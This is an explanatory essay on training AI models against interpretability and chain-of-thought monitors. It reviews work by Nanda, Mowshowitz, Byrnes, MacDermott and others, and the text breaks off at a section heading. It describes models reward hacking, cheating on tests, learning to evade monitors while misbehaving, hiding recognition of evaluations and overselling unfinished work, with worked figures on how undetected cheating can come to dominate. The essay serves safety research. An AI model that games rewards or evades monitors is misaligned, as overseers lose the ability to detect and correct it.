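# Should AI developers train models on interpretability signals? The evidence and the rules

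## What it means to train a model on readings of its internals

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model computes between input and output. Developers use its tools to look for faults that a model's answers may not show, such as deception or cheating on a test. They can also use the tools' readings in training, so that the readings affect what the model learns. This is called interpretability-guided training. It might correct faults that nobody can specify by looking at outputs alone. It might also teach a model to produce readings that show no fault while the fault continues, and developers would then lose an independent check. Booth reported in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026) that some researchers treat the practice as taboo. Others publish experiments with it, and Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has made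 it a central research goal.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters (written $\theta$ below). Training usually starts with predicting text. The model assigns a probability $p_\theta(x)$ to each training text $x$, and the loss measures how badly it did:

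$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text that people wrote. The training algorithm computes the gradient of this loss, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if the algorithm can trace the calculation backwards from the loss to each parameter, a procedure called backpropagation.

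Reinforcement learning usually comes later and needs less from the scorer. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a scorer returns a reward $R(x,y)$, and training makes well-rewarded answers more probable. In its simplest form the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $J$ is the average reward. The gradient here runs through the model's probability of writing the answer. The reward enters as a bare number, so the scorer can be a program that checks a sum, a human rater or a second model. Training learns that an answer scored badly, with no information about which part of the model's computation was to blame.

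Much of the interest in internals comes from this gap. Booth explains that developers reward a correct result however the model reached it, so training also strengthens shortcuts. The best-known case is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### What the tools read

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. They are easy to record but hard to understand. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, said that a computer scientist can look at billions of them within minutes, and that the challenge is sifting through them.

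A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and scores them for one property. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* offers a toy version. Take a model with three neurons, give it many inputs about cats, and average the activations to get, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The line from zero to that point is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a new input whose activations lie far along it probably concerns cats. A real linear probe learns its direction $w$ from labelled examples and turns an activation vector $h$ into a probability:

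$$p_{\text{probe}}(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe leaves the language model's weights unchanged, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used probes of this kind on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. Wehner and Fritz had the model respond to toxic internet comments, averaged its activations over each response, and labelled the responses with a separate toxicity classifier. They trained each probe on 500 of these examples. A model computes in successive layers, and they took the activations from layer 20, where the probes best separated toxic from harmless responses.

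Probes have two weaknesses. Researchers must name the property in advance and collect good examples of it. Probes also find correlations, which may not be causal. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can successfully train a probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Training a model to lower such a probe's score could leave its behaviour unchanged.

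Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a property to look for. This two-layer network describes a model's activations using a very large dictionary of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once, and then reconstructs the activations from that description, with some loss of information. Researchers afterwards work out what each feature responds to. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A training signal built on such features misses whatever the dictionary leaves out.

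### Four ways to put a reading into training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists ways to train a model on its internals. They include using a probe score in the loss, using one in the reward, changing the activations directly, and doing any of these while regularly retraining the interpretability tool.

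**A probe score in the loss.** Wehner and Fritz used this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h_\theta(x))$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the probe counts against ordinary text prediction (they settled on 1). They froze the probe's own parameters, but the gradient passes through it into the model. For a linear probe, the calculation is short:

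$$\nabla_\theta\, p_{\text{probe}} = p_{\text{probe}}(1-p_{\text{probe}})\; w^{\top}\frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

The update contains the probe's direction $w$, so it specifies exactly how to lower the score, by moving the activations back along $w$, and nothing in the formula requires the toxic behaviour to change too. Nanda describes this as a strong signal about how to break the probe.

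**A probe score in the reward.** The general form subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{task}}(x,y) - \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h(x,y))$$

The update is then the reinforcement-learning update above, which does not contain $w$, so training has to find which answers score well by trial and error.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, at Goodfire, used a version with a desirable property in place of a penalty. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion parameters, to repair its own false claims. When a monitoring probe flags a claim, the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct it and writes a response. The reward is a product:

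$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{substantiveness} \times p_{\text{probe}}$$

One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. Because the reward's terms are multiplied together, an unreadable or off-topic response receives little reward even if its probe score is high.

In this design, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the trained model. The trained model can't raise its score by changing only its own activations, because the probes don't read them during training. It has to change the text it writes. This blocks one route to obfuscation, which is misbehaviour that continues but that the monitor no longer detects. The trained model could still write text that misleads the probes on the frozen copy.

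Researchers and commenters disagree about whether withholding the gradient makes training safer. Nanda finds the reward version less concerning, though he says it could still break the probe. A commenter on his post guessed that the reward version would be worse, because a gradient through one probe would mostly disable that probe, while pressure through the reward would teach the model evasion that carries over to other probes. Nanda replied that nobody knows and someone should run the experiments.

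Wehner and Fritz also tried a method between these two. For each prompt, they sampled five responses, used a probe to pick the least and most toxic, and trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. No gradient passes through the probe, and the probe supplies no reward during training. They used its readings only to choose the training data, which makes this method closer to the reward version.

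**Changes to activations during training.** Here there is no score to satisfy. Developers intervene on the computation itself while the model learns, for instance by adding a fixed vector $v$ that represents some concept (a "steering vector") or by deleting the part of the activations that lies along it. For a $v$ of length one:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

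The aim is to control what the model learns from its data. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches both the maths and the voice, and a developer may want only the maths. The company also cites gradient routing, which controls which parts of the network an update changes. Such methods change the learning step more than the activations, but they serve the same purpose and fit best here.

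With any of these methods, developers can keep the probe fixed or refit it as the model changes, say every 100 steps. Nanda concedes that refitting probably makes the method more effective, because an evasion that beat the old probe may not beat the new one, but refitting also worries him more. Training against a fixed probe rewards the model for escaping only one direction, so developers can probably fit another probe afterwards, whereas repeated refitting rewards the model for having no direction that any such probe could find.

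One commenter objected that if the model has shifted its representations once and a refitted probe still works, the next round carries roughly the same risk as the first, so a developer who accepted the first has no reason to refuse the second. Nanda answered that the rounds add up, since each puts more pressure on "the property of being probeable". He seems right about the direction of the pressure, but how many rounds it would take before refitted probes stop working is an empirical question, and he gives no number.

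### Using the same tool only as an audit

An audit applies these instruments to a model whose parameters are fixed. Goodfire has used probes for reward hacking both to monitor models and to train them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) presented the probes as monitors that flag cheating as it occurs. By November, Booth reported, the company was using a probe to penalise models during training. Its researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, told them not to open the file, and penalised the internal pattern associated with reward hacking.

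People who want to keep interpretability out of training often draw an analogy to a test set, the data that developers hold back during training and then use to measure a model's performance. The score is informative because the model had no chance to fit those examples.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English sentences. Anthropic used it in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to believe that it was being tested but did not say so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool registered such recognition more than 5 percent of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, while the rate at which the model stated it was near zero in most. An auditor who learns this will put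 less trust in the model's good behaviour during those tests. If Anthropic had trained the model to lower that reading, a low reading could mean either that the model no longer recognised tests or that the tool no longer detected the recognition, and the reading alone would not show which.

The usual remedy is a held-out monitor, which developers keep out of training and use to test the result. Wehner and Fritz checked three sets of probes after training: those they had trained against, others not used in training, and new ones fitted to the finished model. Goodfire proposes doing this on a larger scale, with one set of interpretability techniques for training and another for testing. This works only if training against one tool does not also make the others unreliable. Nanda thinks more complex probes might survive where linear ones fail, but he lists this among the things he does not know.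 He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a test set, because he trusts no existing lie detector.

Auditing and training are harder to separate than the test-set comparison suggests. Goodfire describes normal development as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. If a developer includes an interpretability tool in those evaluations and keeps adjusting until the reading looks good, the reading has helped shape the model. Its influence is far weaker than that of a gradient, because each round passes on only a little information through a human decision.

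### Why the chain of thought comes into it

The chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before its answer, which Booth compares to a maths student's scrap paper. Training on this text is therefore training on output. Sharkey and colleagues note that the chain of thought makes no direct use of internals and that research has found it is not entirely faithful to how the model reaches its decision.

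The precedent is work on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, where researchers first tested the norm against training on a monitor. They found that models can learn to evade such a monitor while continuing to misbehave. Wehner and Fritz, who cite that work, trace the phrase "The Most Forbidden Technique" to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 applied it to training against one's own interpretability techniques.

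Even a developer that accepts the norm has had difficulty keeping to it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that it had mistakenly exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

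Nanda says that developers currently consider training on behaviour fine and training on the chain of thought bad, and have not bothered much with internals. He sees no principled reason to treat internals like the chain of thought rather than like behaviour. A commenter offered one that is the core of the case for a ban. After training on behaviour, a developer can still check the chain of thought, and after training on that, the internals, but after training on the internals, the developer has nothing left to check.

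In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also noted that OpenAI had reported lower monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour) for GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that monitoring activations has become more urgent. The same facts also make it more tempting to train on activations.

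### Four separate policy questions

People who argue about "training on interpretability" are often answering different questions, one of which is whether anyone should research it. Nanda defends the research because basic facts are missing, including whether a new probe works on a model trained against an old one. He suspects that opponents of the research fear that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, will adopt whatever it produces. Part of his reassurance is that fitting such methods into a frontier developer's training systems would be "a massive pain". A commenter replied that the changes would take him a few days at most, and Nanda granted that the reward version would be only fairly annoying. If the commenter is right, engineering difficulty would delay adoption very little.

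Someone can consistently favour research on training models on their internals and oppose using the method in frontier models. The published experiments use small models. Prasad and colleagues worked with 12 billion parameters, and Booth estimates that the models in Goodfire's November work were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The purpose of the training may also matter. Nanda guesses that using internals to make a model write tidier code does much less harm to later audits than using them to make it safe. One commenter expects developers to use any helpful method until somebody demonstrates obfuscation, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

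Disclosure is an issue whether or not developers should train on interpretability signals. An outsider cannot tell from a released model whether the developer used a probe to train it, but the value of an interpretability audit depends on this. Readers of an audit therefore need to know which tools the developer used in training and which it held out. Anthropic's accidents with the chain of thought suggest that a developer may not always know this itself.

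Each developer could set its own rule on such training, developers could agree on one, or governments could impose one by law. Whoever writes the rule will have to define a reading of internals, which is hard to do, as the discussion under Nanda's post shows. Some reward models, which developers have long used to score answers in reinforcement learning, are language models with a linear scorer attached to the final layer. That scorer is in effect a probe, so a rule against any probe in training could forbid a method the industry already considers ordinary.

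## The theoretical arguments for and against a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, argued against interpretability-guided training in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Suppose a developer has a detector for "unaligned thoughts", meaning internal signs that a model is pursuing something its developers don't want, and trains the model to set the detector off less often. According to Yudkowsky, this training partly encourages better thoughts and partly encourages bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025).

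He didn't say how the pressure divides between the two, and most of the later debate is about that. If nearly all of it went toward better thoughts, a developer might reasonably accept the rest.

Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule in response to an OpenAI experiment in which a coding model learned to evade a chain-of-thought monitor. Under his rule, if an AI produces an output X by some method M, and developers can study M with a technique T, they should train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. M includes both the chain of thought and the activations.

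Mowshowitz thinks that keeping the monitor's score out of the reward is the easy part. If a developer reads the chain of thought, discovers that a model has exploited a bug in a coding exercise and fixes the bug, the monitor has still influenced training. Fixing only the bugs found through the monitor may favour exploits that it can't detect. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. A strict ban on all such influence would stop developers from acting on anything an audit found. Mowshowitz seems to want to limit this influence rather than prohibit it, since he calls the pressure that the monitoring technique (T) can supply "precious" and tells developers to use it wisely.

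### What a probe penalty pays for

In a hypothetical example, a model does coding tasks, and its reward is the task score minus a probe's score for cheating.

| What the model does | Task score | Probe score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the probe detects it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats, and the probe misses it | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Without the probe, cheating gets a reward of 1.0 and honest work gets 0.6. The penalty lowers the reward for detected cheating below that for honest work, as the developer intended, but undetected cheating now gets the highest reward. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because the probe gives honest work and undetected cheating the same score. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the probe score, honest work gets $0.6 - 0.1\lambda$ and undetected cheating gets $1.0 - 0.1\lambda$, so the gap stays at 0.4 whatever $\lambda$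 is.

The outcome then depends on whether training finds the undetected kind of cheating. Mowshowitz accepts that fooling a monitor is harder to learn than giving up the cheat, so a little pressure tends to produce honesty and much more of it produces evasion. A standard result in reinforcement learning reproduces this pattern. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best achievable policy then multiplies each behaviour's original probability $p_0$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

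$$p'(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model works honestly half the time, cheats undetectably once in a thousand tries, and cheats detectably the rest of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy is honest in 89 percent of cases, cheats undetectably in about 10 percent, and cheats detectably in 1.6 percent. Halving $\beta$ lets the model move further from where it started, and undetectable cheating rises to 86 percent of cases. Detectable cheating drops to about one case in 20,000, so a developer who looked only at the probe would think the second run had gone better.

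The size of the gap matters as much as the pressure. If honest work scored 0.95 on the task instead of 0.6, undetected cheating under the looser setting would fall from 86 percent to about half a percent. Nanda makes the same point, arguing that gradient descent generally takes the easiest route, so a probe has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well, but if a good alternative exists, it only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn. Penalising cheating is therefore much safer on tasks a model can solve honestly than on tasks it can't.

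### The reply that all training optimises a proxy

Nanda's main objection to a ban is that developers never train on good behaviour itself. They train on a measurable proxy, such as a rater's approval or a passed test, and any proxy can diverge from what they want. He calls being especially suspicious of training on internals an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard that people apply to one practice but not to similar ones. He also thinks developers may be able to use internals to specify some requirements that they can't specify through behaviour. For example, a developer may want a model to act well for the right reasons, and not only because it has noticed that someone is watching. Both kinds of model can give identical answers during training, and then grading the answers can't distinguish them.

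The reply under his post, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* attributes to Bronson Schoen, argues that internals causally precede the chain of thought and the output, so a developer who has trained on them has no earlier stage left to check. This would hold even if internals were a better proxy than a rater's approval.

Nanda answered that there are many tools for examining a model's internals. Training that breaks one probe might not break probes for other concepts, or activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. He grants that all of these tools might turn out to be fragile. The argument about causal order doesn't establish whether internals offer several independent checks or several versions of the same check.

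RohanS (2026), in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, orders the stages by timescale. A probe reads a fraction of a second of computation, a chain-of-thought monitor reads a whole line of reasoning, and a developer could also judge an agent by the results of months of its work. RohanS suggests that developers might train on the quick signals and keep the slow ones for evaluation, which reverses the usual advice. But the slowest evidence may arrive only after the developer has deployed the model, and a check on deceptive models is most useful before deployment.

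The same proxy argument can also support a far wider ban. According to RohanS, the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks it is a mistake to train even on judged outputs. Developers usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward. Wentworth calls it a uniquely terrible alignment technique. He says it solves some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to notice and fix. He agrees with Nanda that no principled line separates outputs from internals, and concludes that developers should not train on either.

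His alternative is to understand the concepts inside a network well enough to write the desired goal into it directly, without any training signal for good behaviour. Nobody can do this yet. RohanS quotes another writer, williawa, who observes that learning which direction in activation space signals reward hacking is hard, but much easier than editing a network's goals. Anyone who can find that direction but can't edit the goals will probably want to use it in training.

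RohanS argues against Wentworth that training on judged outputs seems to have worked moderately well so far. He thinks today's models are helpful and honest in most contexts, with exceptions such as overselling unfinished work and cheating on long tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wentworth's argument also implies that models will look good to their judges. In most of the exceptions RohanS lists, a model made its work appear better than it was, which is what Wentworth would expect to find first.

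### Byrnes's exception for separate beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are entirely right about language models. But his post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that their objection doesn't apply in the same way to every learning system, citing the human brain as an example.

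People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward responds to something inside a person's learned picture of the world, which is a form of interpretability-guided training. If Yudkowsky's argument held without qualification, we would expect people to learn to believe that their friends are fine, because that belief would stop the bad feeling.

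They mostly don't, and Byrnes's explanation is that the brain keeps beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In his simplified version, a thought or plan is a pattern $b$ on the belief side, and desire is a learned score for it:

$$V(b) = v \cdot b$$

Reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change when predictions about the world turn out wrong. A reward signal based on a belief about how a friend is doing can teach someone to want the friend to be well, but it can't directly change that belief, so "the loop doesn't close", as Byrnes puts it. An ordinary language model has no such division between wants and beliefs, and a gradient from a probe directly changes the parameters that produce the activations the probe reads.

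On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction, crediting a discussion with Rhys Gould. He said he had oversimplified in writing that this design creates no gradient that undermines the interpretability tool. Suppose a probe for deception feeds into the reward, and the system already has two deceptive plans, plan A, which triggers the probe, and plan B, which doesn't. The process of learning beliefs would not push the system towards B, or create B if it were missing. But if the system happened to carry out B, the reward would make it more likely to do so again. A plan halfway to B might also earn a little reward, and the system could move gradually towards B from there.

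The correction narrows the exception considerably. In the formula above, a behaviour with an original probability of zero stays at zero however much reward it would get. Byrnes's design offers roughly the same protection, since reward can select an existing evasion but can't create a new one. He still considers the method much less obviously doomed there than in a language model, because the reward can't directly manipulate what the system has learned about the world.

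He doesn't claim that the arrangement is robust in people either. Someone can learn habits of attention that prevent an unpleasant social reaction even when they understand that another person is angry. Their understanding is still accurate, but it no longer triggers the reaction, so the tool has stopped working.

For the models companies now train, the exception is mostly a research proposal. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to restrict updates from an interpretability-based reward to the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter said it wasn't clear that such parameters exist, or that anyone could create them without making the model less capable. Byrnes allows one other exception, for interpretability so thorough that no bad thought could go undetected, but he calls it a long shot.

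### A model of selection

None of these arguments says how large the benefit must be to justify the risk. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* offers a simple model that does. A scheming model has goals its developers didn't intend and hides them. Before using the monitor in training, the developer doesn't know what kind of model the training process will produce, and divides the possibilities into three shares that add up to 1:

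- $A$, aligned models;
- $W$, schemers that the monitor can detect (the essay calls them weak schemers);
- $S$, schemers that it can't detect (strong schemers).

Suppose training on the monitor removes the detectable schemers and does nothing else. The other two groups then divide the whole between them in their old proportions, and the new share of undetectable schemers is

$$S' = \frac{S}{S + A}$$

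This is larger than $S$ whenever the monitor had anything to detect. The share of aligned models also grows, but under these assumptions someone who worries only about undetectable schemers would never train on the monitor.

Training might do more than filter. It might teach the model something general about honesty, which would favour aligned models over the schemers that the monitor can't detect. The essay represents this by $R$, the factor by which training improves the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers:

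$$\frac{A'}{S'} = R\,\frac{A}{S}$$

After training only these two groups remain, so $A' = 1 - S'$. Substituting that and solving for $S'$ gives

$$S' = \frac{S}{S + RA}$$

The share of undetectable schemers doesn't rise if the denominator is at least 1. Since $A + W + S = 1$, that condition is $S + RA \ge A + W + S$, which simplifies to

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{W}{A}$$

If a developer thinks $A = 0.6$, $W = 0.3$ and $S = 0.1$, the threshold is 1.5. For another developer with a worse training process, where $A = 0.3$, $W = 0.6$ and $S$ is the same, the threshold is 3.

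| $R$ | Undetectable schemers afterwards, if $A=0.6$ and $W=0.3$ | Undetectable schemers afterwards, if $A=0.3$ and $W=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| 1.5 | 0.100 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

An $R$ of 3 nearly halves the risk for one developer but leaves it unchanged for the other. So the more scheming a monitor detects, the more cautious a developer should be about training on it. The essay acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, because more examples should teach the lesson better, but they also show in more detail which failures the monitor can detect. The source of the examples matters too. If they all come from one version of the model, training may well correct it, but if many separately trained versions scheme, training pressure will probably turn some of them into undetectable schemers.

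The threshold is stricter than it looks. Since $1 + W/A = (A+W)/A$, a developer exactly at the threshold gets the same result as if training aligned every detectable schemer and left every undetectable one unchanged. To do better, training on the monitor has to align some schemers that the monitor never flagged.

At the other extreme, training could leave the aligned models unchanged and teach every detectable schemer to hide. In the first example, $R$ would then be 0.25 and the undetectable share would rise to 0.4. The monitor would detect no scheming either in this case or at $R = 3$.

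I think the essay's criterion is too strict for some developers, because it gives no credit for removing detectable schemers. Suppose training turns a fraction $q$ of detectable schemers into aligned models and the rest into undetectable schemers, and a detectable schemer does $c$ times as much expected harm as an undetectable one. Training then reduces total harm if $1 - q < c$. If a detectable schemer is a tenth as harmful, more than nine in ten must become aligned. $c$ depends largely on what the developer would do after detecting a schemer. It is low for a developer that would withdraw the model, which therefore has little reason to train on the monitor, and high for one that would deploy the model anyway. The essay accepts that a developer about to hand important decisions to an AI might want to remove as many schemers as it can.

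To apply the model, the essay suggests running the monitor in realistic situations on several versions of an AI model trained in roughly the same way, such as rejected release candidates. The fraction flagged estimates $W$. The developer has to assume a value for $S$, since no monitor can supply it, and the essay's example assumes less than 10 percent. The essay then concludes that there is little evidence that training would generalise well enough, and advises against training.

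Estimating $R$ is harder still. A developer could build several monitors that fail in different ways, train on some and test with the others, but good results might not carry over to untested situations. The essay acknowledges that its framework replaces one "vibe-check" with another.

A commenter doubted that anyone has enough independent monitors to try this, and raised two objections that the formula leaves out. The first was that training on a monitor ruins it as a measuring tool. The second was that this suits a company that wants to claim success, because the company is hard to prove wrong once the most obvious measurement is useless. A reply under the essay argued that some failures, such as deliberately underperforming on tasks, happen often and do little harm each time, so developers learn little from seeing them again and may do better to train them away. That seems reasonable,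 but the case for training on a monitor is then weakest where an undetected failure would be most serious.

### Discarding models instead of training them

A developer might hope to avoid all this by keeping the monitor out of training, discarding any model it flags and starting again. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that this gives the same equation. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ending up with an undetectable schemer is the chance of getting one at the first attempt, plus the chance of a flag followed by one at the second, and so on:

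$$S + WS + W^2S + \dots = \frac{S}{1-W} = \frac{S}{S+A}$$

For the first developer above, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.143, the same rise as when $R = 1$. So discarding selects for undetectable schemers even though the monitor provides no gradient or reward. It also raises the share of aligned models from 0.6 to 0.857.

Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that discarding models that fail a misalignment detector is a good idea, but training on the detector is doomed. He imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10 percent of which produce an aligned model. The developer has a test that passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the parameters of any model that fails would make it pass.

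In MacDermott's example, 10 out of 100 models are aligned, and 9 of those pass the test. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. A developer who discards models until one passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains with a penalty for failing the test, each failing model can change just enough to pass. All 100 then pass, and the chance of alignment is still 10 percent. MacDermott notes that the 50 percent follows mathematically from his assumptions, whereas the 10 percent is a judgement about how gradient descent would behave.

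In the selection model, his pessimism about training corresponds to an $R$ of about 0.1. Discarding raises the undetectably misaligned share from 9 percent to 50 percent, whereas training raises it to 90 percent.

He also gives an everyday example. Alice wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, so she stops people in the street and asks them to translate a phrase. The first person who can do it speaks French. Bob uses the same test, but he announces the phrase and the prize on a poster, which lets candidates prepare, and the next passer-by looks up the translation.

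This partly answers Mowshowitz's worry about indirect pressure, because rejecting a finished model doesn't train the next one to pass the test. But real developers use earlier results to choose what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random. MacDermott acknowledges that this makes overfitting to the test possible, though he says it is much less of a problem in practice than with training. He also accepts that a poor test helps little. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they pass the test only twice as often as the others, discarding the models that fail raises the chance that a remaining model is aligned to about 2 percent.

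*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to the idea that holding a test back is always better. Whatever the training method, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds after passing} = \frac{\text{pass rate of aligned models}}{\text{pass rate of misaligned models}} \times \text{odds before the test}$$

Training on the test usually lowers the fraction, but it may raise the odds before the test by producing more aligned models. In MacDermott's example, the fraction is 9 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the odds after the test are even. If training on the test made it worthless, the fraction would fall to 1, but training would still be the better choice if it raised the proportion of aligned models from 10 percent to more than 50 percent. That is possible, but it is a large improvement to expect from training on a test that MacDermott assumed to be trivial to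 circumvent.

Cost can also determine which option is better. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so a developer would need between five and six attempts on average to get one that does. If each training run cost $10 billion, as in the reply's example, the average total would be about $56 billion. A company that can afford only one run has to care mostly about whether the first attempt is aligned.

The most damaging objection to discarding, raised by a commenter on MacDermott's post, is that the attempts aren't independent. The same community invents all the training ideas, and successive runs often differ only in small details. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10 percent chance that all the ideas work and a 90 percent chance that none do. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50 percent, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is back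 to 10 percent. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1 percent. A developer who keeps training until a model passes will always get one eventually, even if every model is misaligned, so the pass has to be weighed against the failures that came before it.

The reply to MacDermott recommends running a good test on throwaway models and using the results to drop bad training ideas, rather than discarding finished models until one passes.

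People also disagree about when in a training run to use a proxy. The same reply suggests using it early, because a weak model can't yet fake good values and its values may become fixed before it learns how. The proxy could therefore steer the model while passing is still evidence of good values. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* instead recommends training on interpretability readings only once, at the end, because any later training for capabilities would produce new bad behaviour, and the bad behaviour that survived the first round would be the kind the tool misses. It compares repeated training to a robot that repeatedly removes the people with the most activity in the brain region for anger. Over many generations, people would evolve to be angry in some other region, but a single removal with no further evolution would leave a population that really was less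 angry.

The analogy is flawed because a training run makes thousands of small updates, each of which can build on the last. A single round of gradient training therefore resembles many generations more than one removal. The proposal does include a useful safeguard. It tells developers to evaluate the version from before the interpretability training and to trust the new version no further than that one. This leaves at least one closely related model whose readings the training has not compromised. But the safeguard assumes that training on the readings never makes a model's intentions worse.

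### A conditional rule in place of a ban

By July 2026, the argument had moved towards the conditions under which such training might be acceptable. Rauno Arike's *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) responds to people who had invoked Mowshowitz's phrase against Goodfire. Arike starts from Nanda's premise that alignment training always uses a proxy, whether it comes from outputs, the chain of thought or internals. He would not rule out any of these in advance, but he requires that measures uncorrelated with the training proxy remain available for validation.

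This keeps Mowshowitz's concern about losing the instrument but drops his argument for singling out internals. A commenter under the post reached a similar view, that the real problem is a developer training on every reliable method it has. It also means a developer could break the rule without touching activations, by training on outputs with a judge and then evaluating with a judge that makes the same mistakes.

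Arike goes further and argues that probes are safer to train on than chain-of-thought monitors, for two reasons. First, developers can hold out probes that use other layers or other training data, and can fit new ones after training, whereas no chain-of-thought monitor will find reasoning that training has moved out of the chain of thought and into the activations. Second, people can read the chain of thought but not activations, so a probe penalty doesn't spoil anything that human auditors were using.

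The point about held-out probes is partly right, since two probes can measure different parts of a model while two chain-of-thought monitors read the same text. But a probe fitted afterwards works only if the model still represents the property in a form that a probe can detect, and Nanda worried that after repeated refitting it might not. The argument about human readers has weakened since developers began to translate activations into English and use the results in audits before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Training on interpretability signals could now deprive auditors of useful evidence too, and they will need that evidence more each year if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

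Arike's rule depends mainly on whether the monitors are "uncorrelated", which he acknowledges is hard to measure. Two monitors may share blind spots from the start, or they may make quite different mistakes at first and still degrade together once a model is trained against one of them. A developer can look for shared blind spots before training by comparing which known cases each monitor misses. To find out whether the monitors degrade together, the developer has to train on one of them and have some other way to tell that the misbehaviour is still there. Researchers can do this in an experiment by using tasks on which they know independently when the model has cheated. Arike says that his group, Aether, is working on measuring these correlations, and he advises caution in the meantime about training on any proxy that resembles one used for evaluation.

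## Experiments that reward a model for satisfying a monitor

OpenAI has built coding tasks with an independent check for cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports the effects of adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward.

### OpenAI's coding tasks

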